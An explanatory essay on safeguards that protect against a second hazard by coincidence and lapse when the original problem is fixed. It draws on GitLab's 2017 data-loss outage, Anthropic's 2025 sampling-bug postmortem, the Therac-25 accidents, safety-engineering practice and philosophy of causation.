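# Safety that exists by coincidence and disappears when the intended fix succeeds

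## What protection by coincidence is

Protection by coincidence, or incidental protection, occurs when a safeguard or condition that exists for some other reason also reduces a danger, and nobody maintains it for that purpose. This protection can go unnoticed for as long as it lasts. Once people have dealt with the danger they built a safeguard against, they have a good reason to remove the safeguard, often without knowing that it also reduced a second danger. This can happen in software, in industrial plants and around AI systems that act on their own.

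In one well-documented case, at GitLab, the protection happened to hold. The company's website, GitLab.com, stores programmers' code and the related discussions and task lists.

### GitLab, 31 January 2017

At the start of 2017, GitLab.com kept its user accounts, comments, task lists and project details in one database. The primary server handled all the traffic, and a secondary server held a continuously updated copy so that it could take over if the primary failed. The primary was short of capacity. On 31 January, according to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), an engineer set out to test pgpool-II, a program that spreads queries over several database servers, in the staging environment, a private replica of the site. Every night at 01:00 UTC, an automatic job took a snapshot of the live database (an image of the disk at one instant) and loaded it into staging.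 The engineer wanted fresher data for a realistic test, so they took another snapshot by hand at about 17:20.

That evening the load on the primary rose sharply. GitLab suspected spammers, but later found that part of the load came from a background job deleting the account of an employee whom a troll had reported for abuse. By about 23:00 the secondary had fallen so far behind that copying stopped, because the primary had already discarded the log of changes the secondary still needed. The engineers had to empty the secondary and copy the whole database again. The copying tool printed no message and seemed to hang. They raised one limit and had to lower another before the database would restart, but the tool still seemed to hang. It was behaving normally, since it waits silently until the primary starts sending data, but neither GitLab's instructions nor the tool's manual made this clear.

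At about 23:30 one of the engineers guessed that leftover files were in the way and erased the data directory while logged in to the primary. He noticed within a second or two and stopped the command, but GitLab (2017) reported in a first account, published the next day, that only about 4.5 GB of some 300 GB remained. According to that account, the same engineer had taken the snapshot in the afternoon.

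GitLab was supposed to have several ways to recover its data. A nightly export of the database was meant to go to Amazon's storage service, but the engineers found nothing there. The export job ran on a server that held no database of its own, so GitLab's packaging software could not detect which version was in use and defaulted to an older export program, which stopped with an error when it met the newer database. The job sent an e-mail whenever it failed, but the receiving mail server rejected those e-mails because they lacked the signature required by DMARC, a standard against forged senders. Nobody had tested the exports because nobody had been made responsible for doing so. Microsoft's Azure cloud, where the servers ran, offered snapshots of entire disks, but GitLab had not switched these on for the database servers because it assumed its other backups were enough. The secondary database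 was already empty. GitLab wrote that of five backup and replication techniques, "none are working reliably or set up in the first place".

That left the two snapshots in staging, and the engineers restored the site from the one made at 17:20. Users lost everything they had written to the database after that time. GitLab's best estimate of the loss was about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts. Code and wikis survived because GitLab stored them elsewhere. Restoring from the other snapshot, which was automatic, would have lost almost 24 hours of data instead of six.

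The rescue was clumsy because the snapshot was made for staging. GitLab conceded that such snapshots "are not really meant to be used for disaster recovery". Staging ran on slow disks to save money, so copying the data back took around 18 hours. GitLab also removed webhooks (automatic messages to other services when something changes in a project) from every staging copy so that tests wouldn't trigger real ones. To recover them, the engineers had to build a second database from the raw snapshot.

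After the outage, GitLab decided to use its disk snapshots as backups. In *Hourly LVM snapshots of the production databases*, an entry in GitLab's task tracker, an employee wrote that the daily copies for staging had proved "inadequate as a recovery technique" and asked for snapshots at least every hour, kept for at least 24 hours. LVM is the Linux disk software that makes the snapshots. The hourly snapshots were running by the postmortem on 10 February. GitLab's follow-up list, *Listing all issues related to Jan 31st outage to track their progress*, marks them as done, along with the appointment of an owner for "data durability". *Database*, a page of GitLab's staff handbook, lists hourly disk snapshots, now on different cloud equipment, as the primary backup strategy. Under the handbook's backup policy, GitLab raises an alert whenever a backup is missing, and under its disaster recovery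 plan, it restores its main databases every day as a test.

### Hazards, controls and fixes

A hazard is a condition or event that can cause harm. *Steps needed to manage risk*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, similarly defines hazards as "things that may cause harm". In the GitLab story, hazard A was an overloaded database, which was why the engineer was running a test, and hazard B was the loss of the data in it. Throughout, A is the hazard that a safeguard was meant to address, and B is the one that it also happens to cover.

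A control, or safeguard, is anything that people put in place to prevent or limit harm, such as a lock, a permission, a filter or an approval step. The staging environment is a control because it keeps untried changes away from the live site, and the snapshots were part of it. In *What is a safety ‘control’?*, a 2026 systematic review of safety research, Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell found no agreed definition, and found that authors often use "barrier", "defence" and "safeguard" interchangeably with "control". However, the review included only studies of deliberate measures whose primary purpose is to prevent or soften accidents. Sklet drew a similar line for the process industries in *Safety barriers* (2006), defining barriers as means "planned" to prevent, control or mitigate undesired events, where "planned" implies that reducing the risk is at least one of their purposes.

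GitLab's snapshot was not a barrier against data loss by Sklet's definition, even though it was the only thing that worked as one. The definition makes sense for people who have to inspect and maintain barriers, because they need to know what each one is for. Sklet quotes a rule from the Norwegian petroleum regulator that requires companies to know which barriers they have and what function each should fulfil. But an inventory based on this definition omits incidental protection. At GitLab, it would have listed the nightly export, which did not exist, as protection against data loss, and the snapshots as a testing tool.

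During the evening GitLab blocked the spammers' internet addresses. This was a workaround, a temporary measure that suppresses a symptom until someone fixes the cause. *ITIL Glossary/ ITIL Terms W*, IT Process Maps' glossary for a widely used set of guidance on running IT services, likewise applies the term when a full resolution is "not yet available". Blocking the addresses did not increase the database's capacity, and the next spammer could use different addresses.

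The primary remedy is the lasting fix for hazard A, and once it is complete, the measures people took in the meantime look unnecessary. GitLab's remedy for overload came over the following months and had two parts, which GitLab (2017) described in October. Connection pooling lets many users share a few database connections, and load balancing sends queries that only read data to the standby servers. Together they cut the primary server's processor use from about 70 percent to between 10 and 20 percent. The engineer had made the snapshot that rescued the site to test pgpool-II, a tool that GitLab considered for this work and rejected.

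A fault is masked when another fault or a control hides its effects. *Fault masking* (2015), an entry in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, covers only masking by faults, which it defines as a "condition in which one fault prevents the detection of another". According to a note in the entry, masking may conceal a progressive loss of redundancy. GitLab's rejected e-mails fit both the definition and the note. The export was failing, a second fault in the mail settings kept anyone from hearing of it, and the company left the Azure snapshots off because it trusted the export. A control can also mask a fault, as when a pump keeps a cellar dry and so keeps the owner from noticing the crack in the wall.

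### Four conditions

The subject here is protection that exists by coincidence and disappears when the intended fix succeeds. Four things have to be true of it:

1. The control exists because of hazard A.
2. It does in fact reduce hazard B.
3. No decision to keep it rests on B.
4. Its end comes with the remedy for A: the protection stops because people have finished that remedy, or believe they have.

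An ending of this kind is a lapse. Protection can be incidental without ever lapsing, and GitLab's was.

The engineer took the 17:20 snapshot because of the overload, and it cut the data loss from almost a day to about six hours. Nobody at GitLab kept snapshots for recovery. If somebody had proposed in December 2016 to fill the staging environment with invented data instead of a copy of the real data, probably nobody would have objected that this would remove the last working backup, since as far as anyone knew there was a fresh export every night.

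Protection can be a secondary function without being incidental. Sklet gives the example of a pipe on an oil platform, whose essential function is to carry oil and gas and whose auxiliary function is to keep them from escaping. The pipe's designers know about the hazard of escape and plan for it, so nobody would replace the pipe with a leaky one just because it carried as much. The staging snapshots were different because nobody took their value for recovery into account.

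Philosophers of biology make a version of this distinction. Larry Wright argued that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there, and Godfrey-Smith recounts that Wright insisted on the difference between a function and a "fortuitous benefit". On Godfrey-Smith's reading, the explanation may concern a thing's presence or its persistence. This allows a control's function to change while the control stays the same, because the reasons for keeping it can change. On 31 January, recovery was a fortuitous benefit of GitLab's snapshots. Ten days later it was one of their functions, because the company was now taking them every hour to have something to restore from. The technique was the same, but the protection was no longer incidental because GitLab had made a decision based on hazard B.

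In the GitLab case, the protection did not lapse. No repair had removed the snapshot, so it was there when the engineers went looking for a copy of the database. With slightly different timing, it might not have been. Had GitLab fixed the overload by Christmas, the engineer would have had no load balancer to test on 31 January and no reason to take a snapshot at 17:20. If anyone had then wiped the primary that night, the company would have lost almost a full day of data. This comparison is not quite fair to the fix, because the command that erased the data was part of an effort to deal with an overloaded database, and a healthier one might have spared GitLab the whole evening. But people erase the wrong directory for many reasons, and load balancing does nothing about most of them.

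### Two ways it can end

In the simpler kind of lapse, people retire the control or replace it. The invented test data would have been a replacement. There are good arguments for using it, such as keeping users' details off test machines, and staging would still have done its job. If GitLab had checked the new arrangement, it would have checked whether engineers could still test changes safely, and found that they could. But the copy of the real database would have been gone. A replacement can be harder to catch than a plain removal because hazard A stays covered, perhaps better than before, and nothing looks missing.

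The other kind of lapse involves no control that anyone could retire, because the flaw under repair was itself the protection. GitLab's secondary can serve as an illustration. A secondary that lags behind the primary is faulty, and in its handbook GitLab now sets an upper bound on the lag, accepting at most 60 seconds of lost data if the primary fails. But imagine that someone deletes the wrong customer records with an ordinary database command. A secondary that is running an hour late still holds those records, and an alert engineer can copy them back. A secondary that keeps perfect step with the primary deletes them too, almost at once. Whoever cures the lag also abolishes the hour of grace. (At GitLab today this would matter little, because the company archives every change and can return its databases to any moment in the past 14 days.)

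Removing a control and repairing a fault call for different precautions. A control has a name and perhaps an owner, and someone has to decide to switch it off. That person can first ask what else it does, or switch it off briefly where this is harmless and watch what happens. An engineer who repairs a lagging secondary is closing a fault report, and nobody lists faults as safeguards. The lag usually has to be fixed because it causes problems of its own. If the hour's delay was useful protection, the engineer has to provide that protection some other way before making the repair.

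## How it differs from planned backup, luck and hidden faults

Several familiar ideas in safety resemble incidental protection, and an invented case helps to tell them apart. A noisy compressor stands beside a factory's loading bay, and the firm protects people's hearing by forbidding anyone to enter the bay while the compressor is running. A crane carries loads over the bay only while the compressor is running, and the firm has no rule about walking under the crane. The noise rule therefore also keeps people out from under the loads. When the firm buys a quiet compressor and lifts the rule, people start walking under the crane. Noise is hazard A, a falling load is hazard B, and the case meets all four conditions.

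### Six things it resembles

Defence in depth means placing several safeguards against one hazard, so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. GE's *Safeguards and IPLs*, a page from a software manual, gives the example of a high-pressure separator, a vessel that separates gas from liquid. If the liquid runs too low, pressure can escape into the equipment downstream and burst it. A controller watches the level and closes a valve when it drops too far, and a separate alarm serves as a backup in case the controller fails. Engineers chose both to guard against the same event, so anyone who proposes to remove the alarm knows which danger to consider. The loading bay differs in having only one safeguard against falling loads, which nobody chose.

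A compensating control is a substitute that people knowingly choose when the usual control is unavailable or not yet in place. *Effects That Defeat Risk Reducing Measures* (Busby and Hughes, 2003) analysed 50 accident reports from oil and gas drilling. In one of them, a temporary cover kept people from falling through an opening. Someone mistook it for an extra cover against impacts, and after it was removed an operator fell through. The case differs from a lapse because whoever put the cover there had chosen it to stop falls. It resembles one in that a misunderstanding about the cover's purpose led to the fall. A label explaining that purpose might have kept the cover in place, but nobody could have written one at the loading bay, because nobody had chosen the protection there.

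Incidental protection differs from luck because it has a lasting cause. If a load falls while the crew happens to be at lunch, nothing about the site makes the next fall equally harmless. The noise rule, by contrast, empties the bay every time the crane runs. GitLab's rescue depended on both, since the snapshots came from the way the company tested changes, but the timing of the last one was luck. A firm that learns about incidental protection can decide to keep it, which it can't do with lucky timing.

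A latent fault is a defect that does no harm until something else happens. Rezabek (2013), in *Foolproof Fieldbus II*, a column for control engineers, describes a plant where the output cards of a control computer had a setting that made them hold their last value if communication stopped. The computer failed, the cards held a heater's fuel valves where they were, and the heater overheated so badly that it needed extensive repairs. The setting was the latent fault, and it had done no harm for as long as the computer kept running. Incidental protection corresponds to the running computer in this story: it stands between a danger and the harm, and the danger may well be a latent fault. (Not everyone would call this setting a fault. Rezabek quotes a safety consultant who would choose it, because it avoids unnecessary shutdowns.)

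In risk compensation, people take more risk because they feel safer. Busby and Hughes describe a designer who fitted a device to stop filling automatically in case operators forgot. One operator noticed it and left the filling to run unattended. Such devices are meant for occasional lapses, and Busby and Hughes say they are typically not reliable enough to do the whole job. People have to notice a safeguard before they can rely on it like this, and the harm comes while it is still in place. In the loading bay, nobody thinks of the noise rule as protection from the crane, and people are harmed after the rule has gone.

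Hyrum's law is a rule of thumb from software engineering. It says that once an interface has enough users, someone will depend on each behaviour they can observe, whether or not it is documented. *Hyrum's Law*, a programmer's blog post (tom1299, 2022), repeats an example from the book *Software Engineering at Google*. Programs often store a set of items by hashing, a technique that guarantees no particular order. If an interface returns the items in the same order every time, users may assume that the order means something, and their programs can break when it changes. The maintainers of the interface are in much the same position as the owner of the noise rule, because both provide something they never promised. But the users have noticed the order and built on it, so they are likely to complain soon after it changes. The people in the loading bay haven't built anything on the noise rule,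 so when it ends they have no reason to complain until a load falls.

### What process engineers are willing to count

The process industries have a formal test for whether a safeguard counts. It is part of layers of protection analysis (LOPA), a method for estimating how often an accident will happen. The analyst starts with the frequency of the event that could start the accident and multiplies it by the probability that each layer of protection fails. Suppose a controller fails once in ten years, and each of two layers behind it fails one time in ten. The estimate is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one accident in a thousand years. HSL (2016), the laboratory of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, explained in a presentation that the analyst compares this estimate with a target frequency.

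The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. If both layers in the example run on the same power supply and always fail together, the second adds nothing, and the true figure is one accident in a hundred years. Analysts therefore count only "independent protection layers". *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, a glossary entry from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, defines such a layer as a device, system or action that can stop a scenario without being adversely affected by the initiating event or any other layer. A common test requires the layer to be specific to the hazard, independent, dependable and auditable. A safeguard has to pass separately for each accident scenario, and according to *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a technical note from the consultancy Primatech, the same safeguard may qualify for one scenario and not for another. The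 noise rule, for example, could qualify against hearing loss but not against falling loads.

The protection isn't specific to falling loads. The Petro Solutions, a trade site, gives the strictest version of the specificity criterion, requiring that a layer be "designed solely" for one hazardous event. Incidental protection always fails this criterion because the control exists because of hazard A. A wall that engineers deliberately built against both fire and blast also fails it, so failing doesn't prove that protection is incidental. Primatech lists specificity among additional criteria that a company may use, and the AIChE entry leaves it out of its seven core attributes.

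Independence is the criterion that incidental protection is most likely to meet. People built the control for something else, so it may share few parts with the equipment that causes hazard B. The noise rule, for example, doesn't depend on the crane's hook, cable or driver. But the control and the hazard can still be connected in hidden ways. Primatech gives the example of a safeguard that needs electricity or another utility when the loss of that same utility starts the accident. Busby and Hughes describe a crane whose boom crept past its safe limits after the limit switches had cut the power, until the crane toppled. If the loading bay had a crane like that, a power cut would silence the compressor and let people into the bay just as the boom began to creep.

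The Petro Solutions counts a layer as dependable only if it cuts the risk at least tenfold and is available at least 90 percent of the time. Incidental protection may do better than this or much worse, and usually nobody has measured it. A control may also be good against hazard A for reasons that have no bearing on hazard B. For example, the firm could reasonably let people into the bay if they wear ear defenders, which would satisfy the noise rule but would not protect anyone from a falling load.

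Incidental protection most clearly fails the requirement that a safeguard can be audited. Primatech requires that people can periodically check that a layer prevents the consequences of the scenario in question, and HSL requires documented evidence that it meets the rules. An inspector at the loading bay will measure the noise and check the warning signs, and could approve the rule every year without checking the crane. AIChE also lists "management of change", which means a formal review before anyone alters a safeguard. A well-run factory would hold such a review before lifting the noise rule. The reviewers would ask whether the new compressor is quiet enough and, because it is, could approve the change without considering the crane.

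An analyst is right to leave the noise rule out of the estimate for falling loads, because nobody can vouch for it. While the rule is in force, the bay is safer than estimated. But the estimate stays the same when the firm lifts the rule, even if the real danger has risen tenfold. Losing the rule is acceptable if the firm has done the analysis properly and meets its target with the counted layers alone. It becomes a problem when nobody has analysed falling loads, or when the analysis contains a mistake whose consequences the rule was preventing.

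### What a control is for

Larry Wright argued in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. On this account, the noise rule's function is to protect people's hearing. The rule also keeps people out from under the crane, but that benefit is accidental.

The history of a control, then, shows that it was introduced for hazard A. Chesterton's fence is the maxim that nobody should take down a fence before learning why it was put up. If the firm's managers followed it, they would look at the noise measurements and could then lift the rule with a clear conscience.

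*Functional explanation*, a philosophical essay, uses a pebble in a stream to illustrate a well-known difficulty with Wright's account. The pebble props up a rock, and the rock keeps the current from washing the pebble away. So the pebble is there because it props up the rock, and by Wright's definition that is its function. Hardly anyone would accept this, since the pebble ended up there by chance.

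A safeguard can be in the same position as the pebble. Suppose that a fatal accident under the crane would have closed the loading bay for good and ended the noise rule. The rule has prevented such accidents, so its effect on hazard B helps explain why it still exists. On Wright's account, protection from falling loads would be one of the rule's functions. Yet nobody would keep the rule for that reason, and the quiet compressor will still end it. The third condition for incidental protection therefore concerns decisions to keep a control, not every cause of its survival.

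### Whether the removal is a cause

Suppose the firm lifts the noise rule in March, and in June a load falls on a worker whom the rule would have kept out of the bay. Lifting the rule seems to be one of the causes of the injury, even though the firm did nothing to the load or the crane and only stopped the rule from preventing the injury. The philosopher Ned Hall calls this pattern "double prevention" in *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), and philosophers disagree about whether it is causation.

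In Hall's main example, Suzy is flying a bomber towards a target and Billy is escorting her in a fighter. Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would have shot down Suzy, and she bombs the target. Without Billy's shot she would not have bombed it, so he seems to deserve some of the credit. But the fight takes place hundreds of miles from Suzy, who never learns of it, and nothing passes from one place to the other.

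Hall argues that counting Billy's shot as a cause conflicts with three plausible principles. The first is that causes act through an unbroken chain in space and time, and no such chain connects the fight to the bombing. The second is that whether one event causes another depends on the process itself and the laws of nature, not on outside circumstances. Hall imagines that the enemy pilot was waiting for orders. The bombing depended on Billy's shot if the pilot's base was about to send him after Suzy, but not if it was about to call him home, even though the shot and Suzy's flight are the same in both versions. The third is that a cause of a cause is also a cause. The enemy pilot's alarm clock woke him in time to fly, so he was there for Billy to shoot down. If the shot helped to cause the bombing, then by this principle the alarm clock did too, which is absurd.

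Hall concludes that people use two concepts of causation. In dependence, the later event would not have happened without the earlier one. In production, one event helps bring about another through a connected process. The worker's injury depends on the rule being lifted, but the falling load produces it.

Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, thinks that Hall's principles rule out only some of these cases. Pulling a gun's trigger releases a catch that was holding back a spring. This too is double prevention, yet almost everyone agrees that pulling the trigger causes the shot. Skow thinks the difference is that the catch was already holding the spring back, whereas the enemy pilot had not yet begun to stop Suzy. He counts ending a prevention that is under way as causation, but not forestalling one that has not begun. Hall's objections don't apply to the gun because the catch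 touches the spring, so the cause doesn't have to act across a gap.

By Skow's distinction, a pump that keeps a cellar dry is like the catch. It holds water back all the time, and whoever switches it off causes the flood. But the noise rule was not yet holding anything back in March, because no load was falling, so lifting the rule was not a cause of the injury in June. The same goes for deleting a backup months before anyone needs it. Removals like these are also harder to learn from, because an accident in the loading bay may take years to happen, while a cellar may flood the same night. Skow holds that a preventer still on its way has not begun to prevent anything, though he admits that the line between preparing to prevent something and preventing it can be unclear.

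As Skow recounts, Michael Moore holds that double prevention is never causation. On that view, shooting someone doesn't cause their death, so Moore has to call it a "near-cause", a term he can't define. Sarah McGrath holds that double prevention is always causation, though not always a "making" of harm. James Woodward proposes that people see causation in these cases when the dependence is stable, meaning that it would survive many changes in the circumstances. Skow replies with an example of two pillars that lean against each other. Whoever pushes one away causes the other to fall, even if the dependence is unstable because a helper would have pushed it anyway had the room been very slightly warmer or colder. This is a fair objection to Woodward's claim about what people call a cause, but stability still matters when deciding whether to remove a safeguard. A load that would hit someone on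 almost any working day is a greater worry than one that would do so only after a rare combination of events.

The dispute also bears on blame. Many people think causing harm is worse than allowing it, yet they accept that doctors may disconnect a dying patient from life support, which Skow counts as causing the death. Drawing on Moore, he suggests that such an act is no worse than allowing harm on two conditions. The act must only return the person to the state they would have been in without the protection, and it must have been permissible to leave them in that state from the start. The factory case meets the first condition, since without the noise rule people would have been walking under the crane all along. It fails the second, because an employer may not leave people under swinging loads. The managers can therefore still argue that they didn't know, but they can't defend themselves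 by saying they only removed an extra protection.

The definition of incidental protection requires only dependence, meaning that the harm would not have happened if the control had stayed. Accident investigators can easily miss a lapse if they trace only production, the chain of events that led to the injury. They will follow the injury back to the load and a worn hook, but that chain doesn't include the noise rule. To find the rule, they have to ask why the worker was able to stand there and what would have kept people out a year earlier.

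### Hard cases

Suppose that one engineer at the factory has always known that the noise rule keeps people out from under the crane, but has never written it down. If the engineer has no say over the rule and has never mentioned the crane, the protection is still incidental, because nobody has kept the rule because of hazard B. But if the engineer has twice talked a manager out of relaxing the rule by pointing to the crane, the firm has kept it partly because of B, and the protection is planned, even though the reason came up only in those two conversations. Once the engineer and the manager have both left, the protection is incidental again, although nothing in the bay has changed.

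An auditor applying HSL's requirement would treat all these versions alike, since none of them comes with documented evidence. That makes the test easier to apply, and it is the right test for deciding what to count in a risk estimate. But it doesn't show whether anyone will defend a particular safeguard at the next meeting.

The other hard case is a benefit that people discover later and then rely on. GitLab ended the coincidence by deciding to keep its snapshots for recovery, but reliance can also grow without any decision. Suppose the crane drivers notice that the bay is always empty when they work and stop sounding the horn before each lift. They then depend on the noise rule, much as the users in Hyrum's law depend on the order of a list, and the manager in charge of the rule doesn't know that they do.

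This protection is still incidental even though drivers rely on it every day, because their habit is not a decision to keep the rule. The definition covers protection that will end once hazard A is solved, and the quiet compressor will end this protection. The drivers' reliance makes the loss worse, because when the rule is gone and people walk back into the bay, no horn will warn them.

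## When a control is removed or replaced because its job is done

The loading bay example was invented, and including the crane in the story made it hard to overlook. In real cases, the people who end a protection have usually seen some evidence that the control is no longer needed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, retired a workaround after its engineers found the fault that had made it necessary. A maker of radiation machines replaced electrical and mechanical safeguards with a computer program. The developers of the Linux operating system adopted a defence for a different reason than its inventors had, and left it off on machines where the new reason didn't apply.

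### Anthropic's dropped tokens

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software should always pick the most probable token. Anthropic also uses top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and discards the rest. This prevents the software from occasionally picking nonsense from the thousands of very unlikely tokens.

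To apply the threshold, the software has to identify the most probable tokens. Claude is too large for a single chip, so Anthropic spreads it over dozens, and the probabilities end up on different chips. Sorting them all takes time, so on TPUs, Google's AI chips and one of the three kinds Anthropic uses, the company relied on an operation called approximate top-k. It finds the most probable tokens quickly but makes some mistakes among the least probable ones, where mistakes should hardly matter.

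In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the software on TPUs sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, and they deployed a workaround. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Sam McAllister, Anthropic, September 2025) attributes the error to a mismatch in rounding. Claude calculated its probabilities in a 16-bit number format, which keeps only two or three significant digits, whereas the TPU's processor works natively with 32 bits. XLA, the compiler that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits to make them run faster, as one of its settings allows by default. As a result, operations that should have agreed on the most probable token used slightly different numbers.

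In a simplified example, the most probable token has a probability of 0.4018, which rounds to about 0.4023 in the 16-bit format. One operation finds the highest rounded probability, 0.4023. Another then keeps only the tokens whose unrounded probability is at least that high. The most probable token's unrounded probability is only 0.4018, so it is removed.

On 11 August 2025 the engineers merged a change that contained a minimal reproducer, a short piece of code that triggers a fault on demand. Anthropic used it to trace the December fault to the compiler setting, which was working as intended. On 26 August the company deployed a rewrite of the sampling code that dealt with the mismatch, and removed the workaround at the same time because the engineers believed they had solved the root cause.

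They seem to have been right about the December fault. But with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that the chips process together), approximate top-k itself returned completely wrong results and could lose the most probable token. The workaround had been "inadvertently masking" this second fault, probably because both faults caused missing tokens and the workaround dealt with that symptom.

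The exposed fault was hard to diagnose because it came and went depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Two unrelated faults were also degrading Claude's answers that month. One sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. The other sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English text. Users' complaints therefore pointed to no single cause, and Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake.

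The engineers first saw the top-k fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and withdrew the rewrite from that model on 4 September. They withdrew it from Claude Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing that users' complaints about that model matched the fault. They could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but withdrew the rewrite there too, to be safe. *Model output quality* (2025), the incident report on Anthropic's status page, dates the problems with Haiku 3.5 and some Sonnet 4 requests from 26 August to 5 September. So the fault lasted about ten days on Haiku 3.5 and two and a half weeks on Opus 3.

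For a lasting fix, Anthropic switched to exact top-k, moved some other operations to 32-bit precision and worked with the compiler's developers to repair the hidden fault in the approximate version. The engineers had used the approximate version because exact top-k used to be far too slow, but during the investigation they discovered that it no longer was.

The engineers had a reproducer, which was good evidence that the workaround had done its job, and many teams remove old workarounds with less. But a reproducer can only show that one cause is enough to produce a symptom. It can't rule out other causes. The workaround acted on the symptom, so it gave some protection whatever the cause, while the rewrite removed one cause. Engineers rightly prefer to fix causes, since workarounds pile up and make code hard to understand, but a fix aimed at one cause can protect against less than the crude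 measure it replaces.

Of the cases here, this one best fits the definition of incidental protection, including the requirement that the protection end when the original problem is fixed. A related case from 2026 doesn't fit. A bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, kept dropping the model's record of its earlier reasoning, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic found that an unrelated change in how the program displays reasoning had suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so its engineers missed the bug even when they tested the versions meant for customers. The display change masked the bug, but the masking didn't lapse because someone decided the change had done its job and removed it.

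### The Therac-20 and the Therac-25

A medical linear accelerator treats tumours with a beam of electrons. For tumours near the surface, the machine treats the patient with the electrons and sweeps the beam to spread it over the treatment area. For deeper tumours, it fires a much stronger beam at a target, which turns the electrons into X-rays. The strong beam can kill a patient if it reaches them with neither the target in its path nor the sweeping to spread it.

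In the 1970s Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) and the French firm CGR built two such machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. According to *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), both were versions of older CGR machines to which the partners had added a computer for convenience. The hardware could work without the computer and kept its usual safety features. On the Therac-20, independent circuits monitored the sweeping of the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks, which block a machine from running in an unsafe state, guarded its other functions.

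AECL designed the next model, the Therac-25, for computer control from the start and had it on the market by late 1982. Because the computer could monitor the machine, the company decided not to duplicate all the existing hardware safeguards. One programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from the Therac-6 program. AECL also reused Therac-20 routines for electron treatment.

AECL had little evidence that software could take over this work. In March 1983 it analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. The analysis excluded programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them, and apparently treated the computer only as hardware that might break down. AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ and the probability that it would select the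 wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, but justified neither number. A manager later told a meeting of users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, but when they pressed him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

#### The editing error

Only a fast typist could trigger the error that the two machines shared. The operator of a Therac-25 filled in the prescription on a screen and finished on a command line at the bottom. Once the cursor reached that line, the program treated the prescription as complete and began to set the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds. The operator could still move the cursor back up and change an entry, and the program was supposed to detect the change. While it waited for the magnets, the program ran the same delay routine several times, and the routine checked for changes only while a certain marker was set. The routine mistakenly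 cleared the marker at the end of its first run, so the program missed any change made after that.

Another part of the program, running at the same time, did pick up the change. It controlled the turntable, which moved the right equipment for each kind of treatment into the beam. If an operator typed "x" for X-rays and corrected it to "e" for electrons within the eight seconds, the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The software apparently had no check that the two matched, and the screen showed the corrected prescription and the message "beam ready".

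Leveson and Turner describe how this happened on 21 March 1986 at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. The operator typed "x" out of habit, since most of her patients received X-rays, and quickly corrected it. When she turned on the beam, the machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and showed that it had delivered only 6 of the 202 dose units she had requested. The reading was low because the overdose had saturated its radiation detectors. The Therac-25 often paused for trivial reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed, as operators usually did. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when the second dose hit him. She couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

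AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. The centre resumed treating patients on 7 April, and four days later the same operator made the same correction with the same result. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and repeated the sequence with her until, with practice, he could type fast enough to produce Malfunction 54 at will. An AECL engineer phoned the next day to say that he couldn't reproduce the error, and Hager told him that he needed to type faster.

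Six patients are known to have received massive overdoses from the eleven Therac-25s that AECL installed. An ordinary treatment delivers about 200 rads (a unit of radiation dose).

| Date | Place | Estimated dose in rads | Outcome | Software error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | Loss of a breast and of the use of an arm | Not established |
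| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip injury; death from cancer that November | Not established |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Chronic skin ulcer, surgery, minor disability | Not established |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Death five months later | Editing error |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Death three weeks later | Editing error |
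| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Death in April; the patient already had terminal cancer | Counter error |

The counter error was a separate mistake. The program used a counter to decide whether to check the turntable's position, and skipped the check when the counter was zero. It added one to the counter on every pass, but the counter could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. In Yakima, the operator gave the command to set the turntable just as the counter returned to zero, and the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong place. So investigators have tied only the two Tyler accidents, out of six, to the error that the Therac-25 shared with its predecessor.

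#### Blown fuses in Chicago

After the second accident in Tyler, Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, wanted to know whether the same thing could happen on his centre's Therac-20. At first he couldn't reproduce the error. But the centre used the machine for teaching, and he had noticed that fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped whenever a new class started. This might happen three times a week while the students were learning and then not again for months. Beginners make many typing mistakes and correct them in unusual ways. Borger experimented with their methods and found that certain sequences of edits triggered the error, which blew the fuses.

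On the Therac-20, the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on when the error occurred. They had probably been doing this for as long as the centre had owned the machine, but the only sign anyone had noticed was minor trouble with the fuses.

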